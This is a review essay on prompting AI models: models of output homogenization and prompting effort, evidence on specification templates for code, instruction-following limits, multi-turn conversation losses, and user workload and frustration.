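The effect can also build up over time. Suppose each new AI learns its prior from the previous round's outputs. Its prior is then narrower, so people with unusual tastes have to say more to get the same fidelity. Some of them accept lower fidelity instead, which makes the next round of outputs narrower again. If no taste lies beyond some fixed distance from the mean, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If tastes follow a bell curve, somebody is always unusual enough to keep explaining, so the outputs can't all become identical in a finite number of rounds. Castro and colleagues expect the variance to shrink towards zero but have not proved it.

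People who work alone can stop the decline, because their work adds unusual tastes to the next round of training. Adding human work to the training data also helps, but how much depends on whose work it is. In one simulation, data from the 1% of people with the most extreme tastes kept the variance at 0.57, while data from the 50% nearest the average kept it at only 0.05.

The loop is the most speculative part of the model, because it assumes that each generation's prior comes entirely from the previous generation's output. Castro and colleagues cite research in which collapse did not occur when developers added generated data to the original human data instead of replacing the human data.

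### Does better AI call for more effort?

In the model of Castro and colleagues, AI differs only in its defaults and in how costly it is to instruct. Jahani and colleagues include a measure of how capable it is. They reuse two of the same letters for different things. In their model, θ is the AI's capacity to turn a prompt into a faithful output, s is the user's skill at prompting, and x is the effort the user spends on writing and refining. Both θ and s lie between 0 and 1. Quality is

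Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

This starts at 0 with no effort and approaches a maximum of 1, with each unit of effort adding less than the one before. Effort costs kx, where k is the price of one unit. The user stops when another unit of effort would add exactly as much quality as it costs, which gives

best effort: x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

The formula applies when θs is greater than k. Otherwise, even the first unit of effort isn't worth its price.

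The 2025 version of the paper states that this best effort increases as the AI's capacity does. That is true over only part of the range. Differentiating x* with respect to θ gives

dx*/dθ = (1 − ln(θs/k)) / (θ²s)

This is positive only while ln(θs/k) is below 1, or equivalently while θs is below about 2.72k. After that, a more capable AI makes less effort worthwhile. With k at 0.1, the turning point comes at a θs of about 0.27:

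| θs | Best effort x* | Quality reached | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.70 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 3.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.27 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 3.47 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 2.60 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The quality reached at the turning point is 63% of a perfect result, whatever the value of k. According to this formula, people who accept less than that should work harder when they get a better AI, and people who already get more should work less. Skill enters the formula in the same place as capacity, so this also applies to someone who gets better at prompting.

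The paper's own appendix contradicts the claim in its main text. It derives the "prompting effect", the part of an upgrade's benefit that comes from a change in effort, as

P = (k / (θ²s)) × (1 − ln(θs/k))

The prompting effect is negative once θs passes 2.72k. For example, if a user's θs rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while k stays at 0.1, quality would rise from 0.80 to 0.92 with unchanged effort. But the user is better off cutting effort from 3.22 to 2.60 and accepting a quality of 0.88, so the prompting effect is about −0.05.

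The appendix also shows that the prompting effect increases with the user's skill when k is small enough. The calculation is correct, but it requires θs to exceed about 7.4k, where the effect is already negative. The increase therefore means that more skilled users lose less quality by writing less. The paper incorrectly explains it as more skilled users gaining more from writing more.

In the version published in April 2026, Jahani and colleagues say only that the best level of effort "may change" with capacity. They also assume that k is close to zero because, they argue, another attempt at a prompt is very little trouble. That assumption puts nearly every user in the range where effort falls. With k at 0.01, for example, effort falls once θs passes 0.027.

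Their participants did the opposite and wrote longer prompts for the better image generator. Word counts are a rough measure of effort, so this doesn't refute the formula by itself. A more basic problem is that the formula implies any AI, however weak, can produce a nearly perfect result if the user tries hard enough, but the longer prompts written for DALL-E 3 hardly helped DALL-E 2.

Suppose instead that capacity θ sets the maximum quality, so that quality is θ(1 − exp(−sx)). The best amount of effort is then ln(θs/k)/s, which always rises with capacity. So whether people should write more for a better AI depends on whether it can use details the old one ignored or just gets more from the same words.

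### Can users judge what more detail would bring?

Both models assume that users know what they would gain from more effort. Castro and colleagues also assume that users know their own taste and the AI's defaults. They chose these assumptions to show that outputs become more alike even when users understand the AI perfectly, and they say the assumptions fit experienced users better than others.

It seems doubtful that users know a chatbot's defaults. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested how well people could predict a chatbot's behaviour. Participants first made predictions after reading the chatbot's standing instructions, and their errors were large. After a ten-minute conversation with it, their judgements were even further from the measured scores. Seeing a display of the chatbot's internal activity did help. Ten minutes is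 short, but many people spend less time than that on a task such as writing a toast.

Misjudging the default matters most for people with unusual tastes. In the worked example, nobody's fidelity error exceeds 0.75, because anyone further than 0.87 from the mean knows to explain what they want. Someone at a distance of 2 who wrongly expects the default to suit them, and so says nothing, has an error of 4 instead of 0.36. The finding that the largest errors occur among users just close enough to the mean to say nothing therefore doesn't hold if users misjudge the default. Unusual tastes still take more explaining, because that depends on where the default lies and not on whether users know it.

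People also underestimate how long it takes to use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 participants on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. Participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from no saving. They predicted their unaided speed quite well, but they expected to take 43.3 seconds with AI and took 86.2. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take.

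Using AI earlier in the session made this worse. Participants first assigned to use AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had first worked alone, and they were less accurate about how much time it saved. In terms of Castro and colleagues' model, such people underestimate the effort of working with the AI and so choose to work without it too rarely. That would make outputs even more alike than the model predicts. The tasks were tiny, though, and few left much room for personal taste, so the result may not carry over to work where people have more reason to care how the output reads.

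A second experiment by Jahani and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people know how extra detail will affect the result. In mid-2025, 1,857 people used DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3 to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that had to show a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model scored the logos by comparing them in pairs. As in the image-copying experiment, people with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about a quarter longer than people with DALL-E 2. This time the changed prompts accounted for only 7.2% of the improvement in scores, which could be due to chance, and the better AI accounted for 92.7%.

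People thus lengthened their prompts by about the same proportion when the extra detail helped and when it hardly did. This suggests that they were following a general rule, such as giving more detail to a model that understands more, rather than estimating how much the detail would help with each task. Alternatively, participants might have enjoyed elaborating, or might have added details that they liked but that did not raise the judging model's scores.

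Microsoft Copilot users interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) believed that a more detailed prompt brings a more detailed answer, and they often blamed their own wording when an answer disappointed them. Someone who thinks this way will respond by adding detail, whether or not a lack of detail caused the problem.

Users could learn the true return more easily if they could measure it. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) proposes measuring how much easier a prompt makes it for a particular AI model to produce a particular output. Even a long prompt would score low if it only asked for what the model was likely to produce anyway. But the calculation requires the finished output, so users can't use it to predict whether another sentence will be worth writing.

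The assumption that users know their own taste fails when they have not yet formed an intention. Even those who have one may not compare the output with it. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) recorded nine people building software by describing it to an AI. They made 440 spoken judgements of its output, mostly about whether it worked or looked good, and only 15 concerned originality. In 14 of 54 rounds, they gave no verdict aloud and left the output as it was. They may have judged it silently, but it looks more like they accepted it by default, without examining it, than decided that more detail wasn't worth the effort.

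Finally, users may spell out what they want and still not get it. In the model of Castro and colleagues, a user who puts in enough effort can bring the output as close to their taste as they like. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking people to make an AI model reproduce an output it had already generated. People did poorly with both image generators and language models, even though the target was certainly within the model's abilities. For some results, then, a close match may take far more effort than the length of the prompt suggests.

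### Do outputs become more alike in practice?

The prediction that outputs become more alike holds even if people have no idea whether their taste is unusual. If they all write equally precise prompts, the variance of the outputs is 1 − w. For example, if everyone sends half a bit, w is ½ and the variance of the outputs is half that of people's tastes.

The prediction depends more on how the AI behaves. Castro and colleagues expect that outputs would be less alike if the AI sampled from the tastes that fit a message instead of always returning its single best guess. They also assume that users' messages centre on their true taste. But someone who knew that the AI tends to tone things down could ask for "hilarious" to get "quite funny", which would offset some of the pull towards the default.

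*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised experiments that come close to a direct test. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. In each experiment, half the participants could use an AI assistant however they liked. Half received bonuses for originality and the rest for technical quality.

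Texts written with AI were more alike. The difference was significant in 19 of 28 tests of similarity in meaning and style across the two experiments. The AI's first full drafts were much more alike than the texts people submitted, so users recovered much of the variety by revising, but not all of it.

Bonuses for originality should act like a lower λ, because they make each improvement worth more effort. In the camera experiment, AI users with these bonuses wrote more varied pitches than those paid for quality. The story experiment showed a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant. The bonuses don't fit the theory exactly, because they reward users for differing from other people rather than for matching their own taste.

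Jo and Raghavan conclude that much of the extra variety came from people's own edits, and it does not seem to have come mainly from better instructions. In the story experiment, people paid for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, with no comparable gain in variety. In the camera experiment, they spent hardly any more time on prompts, yet their pitches were clearly more varied. Castro and colleagues count edits as part of the message, but the difference between editing and prompting matters to someone deciding how to spend ten minutes. Once there is a draft, changing a sentence by hand may be quicker than describing the change.

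Participants with more experience of AI kept more of its text, and the people who kept the most produced the most similar work. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users resemble the well-informed users in the theory, although they may reasonably have decided that the draft was good enough.

Only some features of the output become more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI made some structural features of student essays more alike but not others, and that changing the prompt design could make essays more varied with the same AI model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 data-science competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. The way people expressed and assembled their solutions became more standardised, but the range of strategies did not necessarily narrow.

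Castro and colleagues model taste along a single dimension and expect the same forces to act on each feature separately. If so, λ can be high for one feature of a program and low for another. A competitor has good reason to explain an unusual strategy or write that part by hand, but much less reason to care how the AI lays out the code.

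## Which added details improve the output, and when does more text stop helping?

The clearest evidence on which details to add comes from programming, where researchers can run hidden tests on the result instead of asking people whether they like it. For *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Elmira Onagh and Maleknaz Nayebi asked 72 developers to write a small Python program with ChatGPT, and varied how much the developers had to specify before prompting.

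### An experiment with three levels of specification

Half of the participants had to write a function that takes a day's calendar events and the length of a meeting, and returns a list of possible start times for the meeting. According to the task description, a valid slot "should respect typical working hours and should not conflict with existing events."

This description of a program that lists possible meeting times leaves out details a programmer needs, even if it seems clear to a reader. It doesn't say when the working day starts and ends, whether a meeting may begin the minute another one ends, or whether to list a start time every minute or every half hour. Asking for clean, efficient and professional code would not answer these questions, but one added sentence could: "Work from 09:00 to 17:00, offer a start time every 15 minutes, and allow back-to-back meetings."

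The other participants wrote a function that checks whether limited resources can meet a set of requests. Its description similarly leaves out details, such as whether two requests can share a resource.

Onagh and Nayebi divided the participants into three groups of 24. The no-template group could start prompting immediately. The light-template group first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The full-template group also wrote down invariants (properties that must hold in every valid result), prohibited behaviour, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results. For the meeting function, an invariant might be that no suggested meeting overlaps an event, and a rule for choosing between results might be that earlier times come first.

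Each program was then run on 33 hidden tests. Programs from the no-template group failed 21.5 of them on average. The average fell by 8.7% to 19.7 with the light template, and by 47.2% to 11.4 with the full template. Even with the full template, a typical program failed about a third of the tests, and only one of the 72 programs passed them all.

| Kind of hidden test | Failed with no template | Failed with light template | Failed with full template |
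|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Other constraints | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge cases | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaks | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the benefit is uncertain. A simple comparison of the group averages leaves little doubt that they differ. A second analysis, better suited to unevenly spread counts, also estimates a reduction of about half, but with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 76%. That result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

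The study also doesn't show which headings of the full template help most. Invariants and prohibitions have exactly the same estimated link with success, probably because the same people wrote both. Acceptance criteria were associated with worse results, which Onagh and Nayebi attribute to harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the light template had a heading for acceptance criteria and the published version of the full template did not, so people who wrote them were mostly in the weaker group.

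More or longer prompts do not explain the full template's effect, but it may have worked partly by making people think. On average, participants who used it included in their prompts only 60% of the elements they had written in the template. Those who included more had fewer failures, though the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers could separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the details in the prompts by giving some participants a specification that someone else had completed.

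The light template may also be better than the main result suggests. In a second phase, participants had to revise their programs to satisfy a new rule, such as starting no Friday meeting after 15:00. The light-template group then averaged 3.96 on a five-step scale of test performance, close to the full-template group's 4.13 and far above the no-template group's 2.33. The paper does not discuss this increase. Perhaps updating a written specification gave people a second chance to notice what they had left out.

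Specifying more also changed how people judged the result. The no-template group overestimated its pass rate by about 23 percentage points, and the light-template group by about 6. The full-template group underestimated its pass rate by about 22 points, so its members were more cautious than the no-template group but no more accurate. For most software, underestimating is the safer mistake because it leads to unnecessary checking rather than unnoticed errors.

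The tasks took less than an hour, the model was GPT-4o, and every participant had studied how to write software requirements. A newer model might guess more of the missing rules, and people without that training might not know what to put under "invariants". The participants also couldn't look up the right answers, because the hidden tests relied partly on what the researchers considered plausible. Someone describing their own project usually knows whether back-to-back meetings are acceptable once the question occurs to them.

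The same kinds of detail exist outside programming. For Taylor's toast, an invariant could be that every story comes from the user's notes, and a tie-breaking rule could be to cut jokes before cutting any story if the speech runs long.

### How extra text can make a result worse

Some requirements can't all be met at once. When Xu, Chen and colleagues built a test of instruction following in *ComplexIF* (2026), they had to keep certain instructions apart, such as one to answer only with a, b, c or d and one to write a minimum number of words. Users can create such conflicts without noticing. A five-minute toast of 200 words is impossible at a normal speaking pace, because 200 words take less than two minutes to say. The model has to break one of the limits, and may not mention it.

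Requirements can also compete without contradicting each other. For example, a rule about presentation can make the content less accurate. *Instruction Capacity*, a review of research on how models handle many instructions, describes an extreme case, an experiment in which a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

A precise detail may make the output worse if it specifies the wrong thing. For example, an agent that Wen and colleagues tested wrote a better report from a vaguer question. Similarly, a user who insists on three golf jokes will probably get them, even if the best jokes would be about the office.

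Details can also go out of date. When the Friday rule was added, an instruction to offer every free slot until 17:00 became wrong on Fridays. After the revision, four of the 24 full-template programs failed a test they had previously passed, compared with two in each of the other groups. These numbers are too small to show a real difference, but anyone with a long list of standing instructions has to keep it up to date.

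The mildest problem is detail that asks for what the model would have done anyway. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* recommends keeping a detail only if it changes the answer, constrains the work or helps someone check the result. It warns that padding can hide important material, because models make less use of text in the middle of a long input. The tutorial did not test this advice.

### What happens as instructions accumulate

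Yang and colleagues saw compliance fall when they put 19 requirements in one prompt, and tests with newer models show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on formatting rules that a program could check. The share of answers that met every rule fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Many of the rules were awkward, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, and the models met individual rules only 33% to 40% of the time, regardless of how many rules the prompt contained.

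Models did much better with the kind of instruction people usually give, such as keeping to a tone or writing for a particular audience. They met 90.6% of these requirements. But each added requirement is another chance to fail, so the share of answers that met all of them fell from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20.

Other models judged these answers, which may have inflated the scores. Changing the judge moved a model's score by about seven points on average. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) added up to ten instructions to the same task, so that only the number varied. According to *Instruction Capacity*, 65.7% of answers followed all ten when a model judged them, but only 21.3% did when a program checked the rules.

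*Instruction Capacity* summarises an experiment from *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Most of the rules required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
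| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Having more rules to break explains only part of this decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with ten, and if it had passed or failed each rule independently, about 77% of its essays would have been perfect (0.938⁴). Only 23.8% were, so the model probably also became less reliable on each rule. Still, assuming independence, 23.8% would correspond to following each rule about 96% of the time, and a user who can tolerate one missed word might be happy with such an essay.

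*Instruction Capacity* also tested GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on how much work each one involves.

Real instructions for agents are often long. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. *Instruction Capacity* reports that even the best model tested completely followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. *AGENTIF* suggests splitting such work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions.

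It may also help to attach each requirement to the part of the output it concerns. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to draft documents and scored each draft on the requirements it met. When each requirement applied to a single section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, even though some documents had dozens of requirements. When requirements applied to the whole document, it averaged 0.71, even with far fewer of them. Kimi K3 did best on these whole-document tasks but never scored above 0.85.

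Adding requirements to other sections barely affected how well the strongest models handled a given section. This suggests that "open with the office story and end on the golf joke" may be easier to follow than two rules about the whole toast. But the sets of requirements differed in more than scope, and Goldstein and colleagues did not check them for conflicts, so some of the whole-document tasks may have been impossible. The much weaker GPT-5 nano did better on the whole-document tasks than on the others.

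All these scores measure how well an output meets the listed requirements, and an output can meet them all without being good. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model on an existing set of tasks that rewarded it mainly for following checkable rules. Its typical answer shrank from 114 words to about 28, and some answers contained little more than the required words.

### The same details at once or over several turns

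People often give details one at a time, after seeing an answer. To measure how this affects the output, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) split complete requests into pieces and had another model play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

In the full version of one request, the user asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if Jay makes 20 an hour but loses two to melting every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because Jay gains 12 an hour. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the message about melting will calculate three hours, and that answer stays in the conversation.

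Laban and colleagues found that spreading information over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. Listing the same pieces in one message kept 95.1% of the original score, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the information over just two messages also lowered scores. Models tended to answer too early, guess at the missing details, and rely too heavily on those first answers.

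Newer models still have this weakness. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's average score on four of the tasks fell from over 90% to 48.5%. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated all six tasks with five models and found losses, on a 100-point scale, of about 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found a loss in question answering, including when the system could look up documents.

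The smaller losses for the newest models may reflect progress, but test conditions also affect the results. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study and 19 in the repeat. Both figures are averages over the same six kinds of task, but the settings and some of the questions differed.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. So earlier replies can mislead a model, but they can also contain useful work.

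Forgetting is probably not the main cause. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation, its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Having a model first rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request raised the score to 73.9%. The rewriting model also had guidelines drawn from earlier failures, so not all of the gain came from combining the details.

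Xu and colleagues found no loss as conversations grew from four to ten user messages, and models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last one. This seems to contradict the results above, but those rules concerned the form of the final answer, and every model received the same conversation up to that point. In the snowball problem, the early messages lack facts that the model needs, so it has to guess or wait. Conversations can also be much longer than ten messages. *Instruction Capacity* describes a study of 50-turn conversations in which compliance with several constraints fell by more than 38% between the first turn and the last.

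The simulated users were also less helpful than many real ones. They revealed the next piece of information but did not tell the model its guess was wrong. Shao and colleagues found that when real users ran into trouble, they most often corrected the model directly. The measured losses therefore don't show how often real conversations fail.

When the simulated user restated everything at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when the same pieces arrived in one message with no earlier conversation. Someone who has learned from three bad drafts what Taylor's toast needs may do better to put it all in a new chat than to ask for a fourth draft in the old one.

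### Length and information

Two requests of the same length can differ greatly in how much they tell the model. Both of these have 30 words:

- "Please write a really wonderful, heartfelt and memorable toast for Taylor. Make it warm, engaging and well written, with a strong opening, a natural flow and a truly satisfying ending."
- "Please write a five-minute toast for Taylor's retirement party. We shared an office for twelve years. Include one golf joke, leave out the divorce, and do not invent any stories."

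One way to compare the details is by the share of toasts that would fit each one even if the prompt didn't mention it. If that share is q, the detail carries −log₂ q bits of information. A user could estimate q by sending "Write a toast for Taylor" in 20 separate chats and counting the toasts that fit, although this would miss rare cases. The shares below are invented to show how the calculation works.

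| Detail | Share of default toasts that already fit | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| Strong opening | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| For a retirement party | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| Five minutes long | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| One golf joke | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| No mention of the divorce | 99.9% | 0.001 bits |

On these figures, the golf joke carries about 90 times as much information as the request for warmth. You can't simply add the values, because golf jokes are probably more common in retirement toasts than in toasts generally. The twelve years in the office help differently, by giving the model a fact to write about that it could not have inferred.

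Information helps only if it is correct. If Taylor plays tennis, the golf joke still carries 6.6 bits but makes the toast worse. The measure also leaves out how much a mistake would matter. Say the model meets a requirement with probability s when the user states it and q when they don't, and L is the harm to the user if the model misses it. Stating the requirement is then worth about (s − q)L, minus the effort of writing it and any harm it does to the other requirements.

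By this measure, an instruction not to mention the divorce is almost useless in an ordinary chat, where the model has no other reason to bring it up. The same short instruction may be the most useful part of the prompt when an agent is searching ten years of emails for anecdotes.

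## What does specifying cost in effort, time and frustration?

Much of the effort of specifying is thinking that doesn't appear in the prompt. Someone asking an AI to write a toast can type "leave out the divorce" in a few seconds. Realising that the toast needs this instruction takes longer, as does working out why a draft without it went wrong.

### Managing the task and one's own thinking

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compares the user of an AI system to a manager who delegates work to a team. A manager has to know the goal, divide it into clear tasks, decide which ones to delegate, judge the results and change the plan when it fails. This work depends on metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.

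Metacognitive demand is only part of cognitive load, the total mental effort a task takes. For example, typing a prompt instead of speaking it adds to the load but requires little extra self-monitoring. Working out what the prompt should contain adds to the load and also requires more self-monitoring.

To see where these demands arise, suppose the user asks for "a funny, warm, five-minute toast for Taylor's retirement" and gets 700 words of jokes about golf and afternoon naps that would suit any retiree.

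Part of the problem is that the user never identified the goal. People who write something themselves can act on an aim without naming it. Tankelevitch and colleagues give the example of an email to a senior colleague. The writer may adopt the right tone without thinking, but a model may need an explicit instruction. This user wanted to thank Taylor for twelve years of friendship but hadn't put that into words, even privately, and so asked for "funny" and "warm".

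The user also handed over the whole job at once. Writing a toast involves choosing stories, ordering them and finding an ending. The user might have done better to choose the stories and leave the rest to the model, but they would have had to break up the task first.

Next, the user has to judge the draft, and they can get it wrong, since jokes that look flat on a screen might still get a laugh at a party. A good judge's confidence matches how often they are right overall (calibration) and is higher when they are right than when they are wrong (resolution). Someone with calibration but no resolution is right about as often as they expect, but cannot tell which drafts they have misjudged.

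If the draft is bad, the user has to work out why. The prompt may have needed stories, the model may be poor at comedy, or the same prompt might simply produce a better draft next time. Each explanation calls for a different response. The user guesses and types "make it funnier". The second draft has better jokes but has lost its warm ending, and the user still doesn't know what was wrong with the first. *Should I Give Up Now?* (Tie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a software developer who had changed a prompt several times without effect: "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT."

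At this point a flexible user might stop adjusting adjectives and give the model three stories about the office, while a less flexible one might ask for "even funnier". Both have to decide whether to keep using the model or write the toast themselves.

Tankelevitch and colleagues base this account on psychological research and other people's user studies, and make no measurements of their own. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, for example, participants avoided effective kinds of prompt even after an interviewer had demonstrated them. Tankelevitch and colleagues reinterpret this as a sign of low flexibility, though they accept that the system's lack of feedback on the prompts was also to blame. Calling the participants inflexible explains little unless flexibility, measured separately, predicts who prompts well. Tankelevitch and colleagues propose research of this kind.

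### Does AI make work feel lighter?

People who fill in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers often average the six ratings into a single workload score.

In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025) gave the questionnaire to 22 professional developers at the software company SAP. Each developer did 12 short tasks, such as fixing a bug, writing tests or summarising a meeting. Only half of them could use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for the first six tasks, but everyone could use it for the last six.

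Workload scores were roughly a third lower when developers used only Copilot's chat than when they worked without Copilot. They were close to half as high when developers used only the suggestions that Copilot inserts in the code without a prompt. The difference between chat and suggestions was not statistically significant, so these results don't show that avoiding prompt writing reduced workload further. Developers who used both during the same task reported no clear reduction in workload.

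Between the two sessions, the developers kept a diary for three ordinary working days. They recorded 445 tasks and used AI for 120 of them. In the diaries, by contrast, developers reported higher cognitive load on the tasks done with AI, although they also felt more productive on them. The test statistic implies that all 21 developers who used AI during those days rated their AI tasks higher for load, on average, than their other tasks.

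Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that the extra load came from switching between coding and different ways of using the AI. But developers may have used AI for their harder tasks. They did not rate difficulty separately in the diary, and the comparison did not adjust for it. A developer's day probably also includes routine messages and meetings, which are less demanding than coding and give less reason to use AI.

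The diary also used a single rating of cognitive load instead of the NASA-TLX, so the two results aren't measures of quite the same thing. Together they suggest that AI made short, simple tasks feel easier and that developers used it when their work was demanding, but they don't show that it made everyday work more demanding.

*Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in workload between students who prompted DALL-E 3 for images and students who searched a website of real buildings. The 36 students, half in each group, sketched a laboratory building and then spent up to 30 minutes revising the sketch. The change in workload differed between the groups by 0.07 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 lower with AI to 0.60 higher, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in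 either direction.

The average may also hide changes that cancelled out. Compared with the students who searched, those who used AI reported a fall in physical demand, but their frustration rose by 0.76 standard deviations (just short of statistical significance). The six ratings were only weakly related. Their internal consistency, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.24 after the first sketch and 0.44 after the revision, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A single workload score may therefore not show when a tool saves labour but frustrates its users.

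Results also depend on what using AI is compared with. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which design students reported less load with AI than when sketching by hand. Asking a model for pictures may well be easier than drawing them but no easier than looking through photographs.

The largest reduction in reported workload was in the smallest study, *Asking Questions the Right Way*, which had four participants. Their average NASA-TLX score fell from 39.6 to 21.7 when a system helped them build their prompts through questions and answers. With this help, all four got a satisfactory result from the model in one turn, compared with between one and twelve turns without it. But that turn followed a conversation about the prompt, so some of the work had only moved earlier. The study can illustrate how such help might feel, but four people are too few to show how much effort it would save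 others.

### What makes people frustrated, and when do they give up?

Tie and colleagues watched 21 students and five professional developers use ChatGPT to build a web page. The participants thought aloud and had no time limit. In 58% of the exchanges, ChatGPT's answer didn't help or needed further work. Common problems included missing parts, missing set-up steps and far more text than the participant wanted.

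In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 26 participants said they had wanted to stop using ChatGPT at some point. The paper sometimes describes these 17 as having abandoned it, which is a stronger claim. Most of the 26 still rated ChatGPT as helpful overall, so those who had wanted to stop didn't necessarily regret using it.

Some people stopped prompting because they no longer trusted the answers. One developer decided after two exchanges that ChatGPT was no good at small fixes, paused for over two minutes and then edited the code by hand. Others stopped because they couldn't say what they wanted. After five exchanges, one student said, "I can't really describe it to ChatGPT", and worked alone for about 19 minutes. A better model might have kept the developer from giving up on it, but the student needed help putting the request into words. Others accepted a result that fell short of their expectations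 because another prompt didn't seem worth the effort.

In the paper's statistical analysis, the odds of wanting to give up were about 11 times as high after an unhelpful answer as after a helpful one. If the chance were 10% after a helpful answer, for example, it would be about 55% after an unhelpful one. A partly helpful answer roughly tripled the odds, while each additional prompt lowered them by about a sixth.

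The direction of the first result is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The analysis has 302 observations, one for each part of the task that a participant worked on, but each participant reported only once on wanting to give up, so it can't show that a particular bad answer from the AI led to that wish. The measure of helpfulness is also partly circular, because Tie and colleagues counted an AI answer as unhelpful if the participant deleted all its code or started again, which people tend to do when they give up.

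The link with the number of prompts has a similar problem. People who stop using ChatGPT send fewer prompts, so the result doesn't mean that a frustrated user would feel better after sending three more prompts.

Six more developers did the same task with GPT-5.1. It often produced a nearly complete page from a screenshot, but the same kinds of failure returned when the developers tried to correct details. In the most common failure, changing the prompt didn't really change the answer. "The more I try to fix this, the worse it gets," one developer said. Getting much the same answer again would be especially discouraging for someone trying to find out whether the prompt was at fault, because changing the prompt is the obvious test.

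Frustration is much harder to see in ordinary chat logs. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates over an academic year. They found "wrong" 80 times, "doesn't work" 34 times and "try again" six times, while ChatGPT wrote "I apologize" 415 times.

Students often became more polite after a mistake, so a search for angry words can miss conversations in which ChatGPT failed. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong answers to a logic quiz, and the student patiently asked the question again and then reassured it that "there is no issue tho".

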